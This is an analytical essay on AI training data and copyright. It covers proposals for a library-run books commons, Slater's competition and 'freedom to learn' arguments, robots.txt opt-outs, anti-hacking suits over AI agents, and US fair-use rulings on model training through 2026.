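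The same controls make HathiTrust an awkward precedent for AI. The authors acknowledged that its tools do not allow the kinds of processing that training requires, and they treated it as evidence that a commons was possible rather than as one ready for use. A developer has to run the full text through its own model on many chips, so the library must either send the books to the developer or host the training itself. Sending the books out would weaken the safeguards that the court noted, while hosting large training runs would require far more computing power than a library usually has.

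The authors warned that this route would probably bring expensive litigation, and that a US court could award billions of dollars in damages if the safeguards proved inadequate. That scale is plausible, because some 10 million of HathiTrust's books are in copyright and the legal minimum of $750 each would total $7.5 billion, though only works with a timely registration qualify. But US courts must waive these damages for a nonprofit library that had reasonable grounds to think its copying was fair use. A commercial host therefore faces a greater risk, which is one reason to leave the job to libraries.

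Contracts are another difficulty, because Google attached conditions to the copies it gave libraries. Tarkowski and colleagues thought Google was unlikely to share its own copies while they gave it an advantage. They suggested that lawmakers could remove the obstacles to sharing existing scans, or even compel their holders to share them. Google, where Slater and Masiello used to work, would then lose one of its advantages. Tarkowski and colleagues saw little sense in scanning the same books again, and thought new scanning would do more good in languages that Google's project, with its emphasis on libraries in English-speaking countries, had largely missed.

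### Opt-outs, access and payment

A commons would also need rules on whose books it includes and who may use them. The authors thought that asking every rightsholder for permission first would make the collection much less useful, for the same reason that licensing fails. An opt-out, under which a work may be used unless its rightsholder objects, would reduce its usefulness less. Most owners do not manage their books and would never object, and a language model can improve without the most famous writers' books. Rightsholders might also be able to refuse commercial use while allowing research, as EU law already lets them do.

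The opt-out is a sensible design, but it won't satisfy an author who believes that training requires consent. It preserves most of the collection because most rightsholders will never hear of it. It is also hard to administer, since an author and a publisher may disagree about the same book, an anthology may have dozens of rightsholders, and someone has to check that each objector has the authority to object.

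The collection's managers could release it to everyone, as EleutherAI did with the Pile, or only to approved users. Requiring approval would let them demand responsible behaviour in return, but they would then have to define and police it. Fees could pay for upkeep, and the managers could charge commercial or heavy users more. The precedent was Wikimedia Enterprise, through which the foundation behind Wikipedia charges large companies for high-volume access to its content. Workshop participants also discussed having large commercial users pay into a fund for contributors of training data or for writers generally.

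Tarkowski and colleagues called their paper descriptive and chose none of these arrangements. They said that even the word "commons" did not commit them to a form of governance, and they left room for a data trust, in which trustees manage the collection for others. They did conclude that building a books commons of some kind was urgent. But they conceded that its benefits might still go to a few large firms if AI markets reward only the biggest. This concession is serious because wider competition was one of their main reasons for wanting a commons. Free books help every developer, but the companies with the most computing power can do the most with them. Charging those companies more would offset this only in part.

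### What libraries built and planned

Harvard was the first to release a very large collection, using public-domain books. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes 983,004 volumes that Google had scanned from Harvard's library since 2006, containing about 242 billion tokens in over 250 languages. Harvard had to retrieve the scans of its own books from Google's system, which took at least 15 days. It used HathiTrust's records to decide which books were in the public domain. About 60% of the whole scanned collection dates from 1820 to 1920.

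Though large by a historian's standards, the collection is small compared with what leading AI companies use. The Associated Press, in a passage quoted by infoDOCKET (2025), called it "just a drop" of what goes into the most advanced systems. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, over 60 times as many as the collection contains. Cargnelutti and colleagues at first released the collection under a noncommercial licence and asked users for contact details. Microsoft and OpenAI had funded the work with unrestricted gifts.

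Developers have used the Harvard books to train models that imitate the language of the past. *Institutional Books* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) lists two such models, TypewriterLM and talkie-1930. TypewriterLM drew almost 98% of its training text from the Harvard books, and its training text ends before 1913. The training text for talkie-1930 ends before 1931. The developers of K2-V2, a modern reasoning model, used the books as a source of long documents, much as one would expect from the 2024 paper. Lowry-Duda and colleagues also measured how well a small modern model could predict the text of each book. The model did steadily worse on older books, partly because of errors in scanning old print.

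Slater and his co-authors may not have influenced the Harvard project at all. The project's 2025 report does not list their paper among its references, and the scanning began 18 years before they wrote. The clearest case of influence is Open Future's *Outline for a European Books Data Commons* (2025), which states that the idea builds on the earlier work with Proteus Strategies and Creative Commons. Paul Keller, who wrote the outline, was also one of the 2024 paper's four authors, so the outline is better evidence of continuity than of outsiders taking up the proposal.

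Keller started from the fact that Google had made a separate agreement with each European library. Each library can use the scans of its own books, but only Google has them all. The proposed commons would bring the public-domain scans together on infrastructure that the libraries control. The libraries would also govern the commons, which settles a question the 2024 paper left open. Noncommercial users would have free access, while commercial developers might have to register, state their purpose and pay. Keller put the running costs at €500,000 to €750,000 a year, including at least four staff. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model, but Open Future found no public funding that would reliably cover it and looked to AI developers for support, so a collection meant to reduce dependence on large technology companies might rely on them for its budget.

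American libraries have gone further with in-copyright books. In *Books are Big AI's Achilles' Heel* (May 2024), Cohen and Hansen called for a library-managed collection that researchers and companies of all sizes could use. Dan Cohen runs Northeastern University's library, and Dave Hansen heads Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for writers who want their work to reach the public. They recommended the books data commons paper as further reading, so they knew of it, but they may not have got the idea from it. In March 2024, *Between Copyright and Computer Science* had already proposed that libraries open their Google scans to academics who train language models.

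Cohen and Hansen's essay led to a planning project called the Public Interest Corpus, to which the Mellon Foundation gave $350,000 (Cohen, 2024, *Books, AI, and the Public Good*). The final report appeared in April 2026. According to Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* (2026), the people consulted wanted a service for academic and nonprofit researchers, and the report recommended working with an existing body, with HathiTrust the natural candidate. The report relied on fair use for copyrighted books but urged extra care over commercial applications and the terms of old scanning contracts. *A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest* (Cohen, 2026) adds that the service should verify its users and keep the data in a secure environment, much as HathiTrust already does.

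In August 2026 the Mellon Foundation awarded HathiTrust and its two partners $5 million over five years to put the plan into practice, under the name Transparent Books. The collection has grown to 19 million volumes, and the partners intend to supply text for uses that include building specialised language models. If they succeed, they will remove the main limitation that Slater and his co-authors saw in HathiTrust, at least for scholars. But according to *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books* (Cohen, 2026), the service will be for noncommercial use only. That restriction makes the fair use case easier to defend, but it excludes the start-ups that Slater and Masiello wanted to help in 2023. A small company that wants recent books for a commercial model must still license what it can, or scan printed copies and rely on the courts to allow it.

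## Training data, copyright and the freedom to learn, 2024 to 2026

That small company's legal options depend on the law of training data, which Slater took up in the summer of 2024. That May, the US Justice Department and Stanford University held a workshop on competition in AI. The department accepted public comments until 15 July, according to its *Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence*. Slater sent a short letter, *Comment in re* (2024), which he alone signed.

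Slater argued that AI developers need training data and that large companies already have much more of it than newcomers. If developers had to get permission for everything, only companies with their own data or a big budget could carry on. He gave Google's collection of scanned books as an example. He expected licensing money to go mainly to large media companies, since one artist's work adds almost nothing to a model trained on billions of items. He also argued that rightsholders who controlled training would become gatekeepers in fields far from the arts, such as healthcare and education. He cited ClimateGPT, a family of language models for climate research.

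A rough calculation supports Slater's point about individual artists. If a developer paid $1 billion for the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3, and divided the money by length, the author of a 100,000-word novel would get about $9. Real licences can pay more when the buyer wants particular books, though most authors will never be offered one. In late 2024, for example, HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a title for a three-year AI licence.

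Slater also complained that the workshop's session on creators had ignored artists who use AI. He quoted a filing to the US Copyright Office in which dozens of artists wrote that they used generative tools to make new works and had no interest in replicating existing ones. A paper for the event by the musician David Lowery, one of the panelists, raised the possibility that AI datasets would displace musicians' existing income. The paper is quoted in The Trichordist's *@davidclowery Panelist at @JusticeATR and @StanfordGSB Workshop on Promoting Competition* (2024). Slater's letter describes that kind of concern as an interest in inhibiting competition, which is accurate but doesn't address the problem of musicians losing work.

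Competition law could also work against developers. *Generative AI*, an article on the George Mason Law Review's website, argues that copying allowed under copyright law might still be unfair competition, and notes that the Federal Trade Commission raised a similar possibility in 2023.

### A reader and a reader's machine

Slater made a broader argument in a podcast conversation with Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a firm he has advised. The firm published the episode without a date, but Slater says two events from early June 2026 happened the previous week, so they probably recorded it around mid-June.

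They discussed the freedom to learn. Perault (2026) had defined this that February in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* as the liberty to inquire and experiment "without censorship or gatekeeping", along with the access to knowledge and tools that makes the liberty real. In practice, people who can lawfully access information may read, analyse and build on it.

Slater argued that people who buy a printed book can study how the author structures a story, reuse the facts or use the book as a doorstop, regardless of what the publisher would prefer, and that they keep these freedoms when they use a machine. He has watched some 30 science-fiction films and tried to work out their common themes. He argued that he would still be the one learning if he had an algorithm look for the same patterns. He answered the objection that machines have no rights by saying that the right belongs to the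 person using the machine.

The analogy works well for someone who asks an AI tool to summarise an article she has already paid for, but less well for training. A company that trains a model on millions of books is building a product for customers who may never have had access to those books. It also copies the books, which an ordinary reader does not do, and copyright regulates copying.

Slater's case for training therefore also relies on the limits of copyright. He argued that training extracts facts, ideas and patterns that nobody owns, and that a model which doesn't reproduce the original text doesn't replace it. This argument doesn't cover selling copies of the latest Stephen King novel, even if a model produced them. Memorised text is a harder case. Music publishers suing Anthropic allege that its model readily reproduces whole song lyrics. Slater expects courts to treat the user as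 the person who made an infringing output, and to hold the developer liable only in certain circumstances, such as when it knew about the infringement and contributed to it. Courts might also ask whether the developer had filtered outputs or removed duplicates from its training data, which makes memorisation less likely. This forecast favours developers, whom rightsholders accuse of doing the copying themselves.

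Slater considers summaries lawful within limits, which a court may have to define. In October 2025 Sidney Stein, the New York judge hearing the consolidated copyright cases against OpenAI, let authors pursue a claim that ChatGPT's detailed plot summaries infringed their novels. Sag, a law professor whose work Slater cites, raised the possible consequences for Wikipedia, where volunteers write similar summaries.

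### robots.txt and opting out

Slater's model for balancing readers' and publishers' interests is robots.txt, a website's file of rules for crawlers. The early web let anyone write a browser or a crawler, and some crawlers overloaded small servers. Site owners and programmers settled on a simple, standard file that any crawler could read. This let Yahoo check each site's rules automatically, since it could never have negotiated with every website separately.

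Nothing forced search engines to obey robots.txt. Slater thinks they did so out of self-interest, because ignoring it would have driven more websites behind logins and paywalls. Google similarly let rightsholders keep their books out of the Google Books search index, although neither the law nor the court that later upheld the project required this. Slater said Google had to go on dealing with publishers and wanted an arrangement both sides could accept. He also defended some exceptions. The Internet Archive, for instance, may ignore robots.txt on certain government sites because its job is to preserve the historical record.

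Search engines sent visitors to the sites they crawled, and publishers fear that AI developers will not. Slater took this concern seriously. Wikimedia gives its content away but still has to pay for servers, and it loses potential contributors when people read its articles through a chatbot. Newspapers see AI companies worth trillions of dollars reusing facts that reporters gathered. Slater described their complaint as "You're making a dollar, I'm not even getting a dime". He preferred commercial deals and technical standards to new property rights in facts. He had less sympathy for publishers that want to stop paying subscribers from using AI assistants to read articles.

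One of Slater's examples of cooperation was a new Google setting that let publishers opt out of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. However, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026), Google launched the setting on 3 June, the same day the UK's competition regulator imposed a binding requirement on the company. Until then, publishers who opted out had also lost visibility in ordinary search. Slater acknowledged that compliance is now partly a regulatory matter for Google. Self-interest worked as a safeguard when many search engines needed websites' goodwill, but it is weaker now that websites depend so heavily on one company.

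The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains robots.txt, is working on a version for AI that would let websites, for example, allow search indexing but refuse model training. In November 2025 the working group was "back to square one" after failing to agree, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025). By March 2026 it had dropped many of the contentious terms, according to its minutes (IETF, 2026). Paul Keller, one of Slater's co-authors on the books paper, co-wrote the April draft. Slater was optimistic about agreement on training and search, but thought other questions would be harder, such as whether a website could tell a user's browser not to summarise a page.

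### Contracts and anti-hacking law

A publisher can also try to restrict machine reading through its terms of service. Slater said companies should not be able to use contracts to take away rights that copyright law leaves with the public. He relied on X v. Bright Data, in which a court refused to enforce the social network X's terms against a company that collected public posts. The court reasoned that X would otherwise control access to data it did not own. Perault added a 2003 case in which Ticketmaster failed to stop a competitor from linking directly to its inner pages. The competitor had not agreed to a contract merely by visiting the site.

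These cases do not establish a general rule. Slater and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that contracts in the United States are generally thought to override fair use. Slater called the law "a moving target", and much may depend on whether the reader clearly agreed to the terms.

Slater took a firmer line on breaking access controls. He argued that a developer may not bypass a paywall and then defend it as learning, just as nobody may break into a bookshop to study the books. Some publishers want robots.txt to count as an access control, but Judge Stein rejected that theory in December 2025, comparing the file to a keep-off-the-grass sign. Slater said the major developers claim to respect paywalls, though this is in dispute. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, and that their claims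 included circumvention.

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to Amazon and shop for its user. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, and Amazon alleged that Comet had not done so. In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to stop accessing its users' Amazon accounts. Slater saw the case as a company trying to control how customers view its shop. Amazon can display advertisements and its more profitable products first, while an assistant is supposed to do what the user wants.

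In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. It held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The holding is close to Slater's argument about a reader's machine, but ZwillGen notes that the court decided only the question of access, on these facts and at a preliminary stage. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that websites will now rely more on their terms of service, which would make Slater's unsettled question about contracts more important.

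### What US courts have decided about training

Slater predicted that US law would have "a very clear answer" on training. By the time he said this, two federal judges in California had ruled for developers, but they disagreed about whether training a model is like a person learning.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that training language models on books was fair use. He found it highly transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose instead of replacing the originals. The authors who sued feared a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well because those children might grow up to write competing books.

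Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because a teacher cannot give one person the means to produce countless competing works in very little time. He ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of harm, but he thought that training without permission would often be unlawful. His main concern was market dilution, the harm done by large numbers of works that compete with the originals without copying their expression. Dilution might barely affect a famous novelist but could cost a little-known romance writer many sales.

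Dilution matters to Slater's case because it turns the difference in scale between people and machines into a legal argument. Its supporters say that copyright exists to encourage people to write, and that cheap imitations can remove that incentive even if they copy no sentences. Opponents reply that copyright protects authors from copying, not from competition. In July 2025, Lee (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that he disagreed with Chhabria on dilution and urged Congress to wait for the courts. Slater's competition argument favours the opponents, since he wants new works to compete with old ones. But he did not discuss dilution in the conversation, and saying that a model produces new works doesn't answer the claim that new works can cause harm.

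The US Copyright Office accepted the dilution theory in a draft report of May 2025, which does not bind judges. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It rejected the comparison with human learning, partly because people remember works imperfectly while a computer makes exact copies. EFF objected in *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training* that the office was making a policy judgment instead of applying precedent.

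Both California judges also considered pirated books. Anthropic had downloaded over seven million of them, and Alsup held that keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use, even though training was. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads together with the training they were for and ruled for Meta, but he left open a claim that Meta had shared books with other downloaders.

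Slater read Alsup's decision narrowly, as based on Anthropic keeping the books and perhaps securing them poorly. He also doubted that a book in a file-sharing download differs much from one on a web page. But Alsup had also objected to the downloading itself, and doubted that any developer could justify taking pirated copies of books it could have bought. Lee considers that remark non-binding and disagrees with it. If other judges follow Alsup, small developers will find the cost hardest to bear. At $3,000 each, the 170,000 books in Books3 would cost $510 million. Scanning that many books at Google's reported $16 each would cost about $2.7 million, plus the price of the books.

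The first appeals court ruling on AI training went against a developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractors wrote training questions based on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that copying the headnotes was not fair use. The court called the copying "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. Ross could have written its own questions from about ten million free court opinions, and the judges held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

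Ross had closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, so the case illustrates Slater's warning that copyright can protect an incumbent. But Ross wanted to replace the product it copied from, and it already had free access to the law itself. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A chatbot that writes news summaries may compete with the newspapers it was trained on, but one that helps a student with chemistry doesn't compete with the novels in its training data in the way Ross competed with Westlaw.

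The next major fair use ruling may come from Judge Stein, who in October 2026 was considering OpenAI's request to decide the issue without a trial. The Justice Department supported fair use for training in a filing that September, two years after receiving Slater's letter, though the letter may not have influenced the filing. According to Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI*, the department distinguished "some loss of sales" from significant competition by a substitute.

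### Licences, computing and a levy

Rightsholders also argue that developers can pay for licences. In a brief opposing OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, listed licensing deals that OpenAI had made with the Associated Press, Amazon with The New York Times, and several record labels with AI companies. It relied on a 1994 appeals court decision, binding on Judge Stein, that counted lost licence fees as market harm when a company copied scientific articles it could have licensed.

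A missing licence fee can't by itself prove that training isn't fair use, because a developer needs a licence only if that is already true. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count such fees. Slater also objected on practical grounds that there are over a billion websites and nobody manages the rights to most of them, as with most twentieth-century books. He argued too that fair use had created the AI licensing market, because without freely available data there would have been no such models to license works to. That may be true of the first models, but it doesn't show that developers should get The New York Times free now that they can buy a licence. Courts or lawmakers could require payment where a licence is easy to buy and allow free use elsewhere.

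Slater advised lawmakers to adopt clear, broad exceptions for training and other computational analysis, while keeping the bans on break-ins and infringing copies. He also wanted them to reconsider how far contracts, anti-hacking laws and digital locks can restrict a reader, without forcing every service to open up to competitors. In his post, Perault also called for a government-backed pool of open data.

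In Slater's view, public data helped OpenAI and Anthropic get started, and copyright's limits have always been "a core anti-monopoly lever". But both companies also needed billions of dollars to pay for computing, much of it from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Fair use can help newcomers displace incumbents, but it doesn't prevent those newcomers from becoming incumbents themselves. Google, for example, grew with the help of rulings that let search engines copy web pages. Fair use also leaves Google with its scanned books and much of the advantage from YouTube's enormous video collection.

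The cost of computing affects who would gain from free data. A $10 million data bill would add a tenth to the cost of a $100 million training run, but it would end a $50,000 project to adapt a model for farmers or nurses. Free data would therefore help small, specialised developers most, and would probably produce few new rivals at the frontier. The Justice Department says its workshop also covered competition in AI hardware, but Slater's letter addressed only data.

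To share the gains, Keller proposed in 2025 that commercial AI companies pay a levy to support the information commons they draw on. They would not need permission to train. Many European countries already have a similar levy for private copying, charged on blank media and devices and paid to rightsholders. If the rate were 1% of revenue, a company with $10 billion in sales would pay $100 million, while a start-up with no sales would pay nothing. Under licensing, the start-up would usually have to pay before its product earned anything.

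A levy would not satisfy authors who want the right to refuse. Someone would also have to divide the money, and large publishers would lobby for most of it. News Corp, for example, did well from Australia's media deals. Slater has taken no known position on the levy, but it is compatible with his objection to permission requirements. It would give Wikimedia and the newspapers a share of the income without letting them decide who may build a model.
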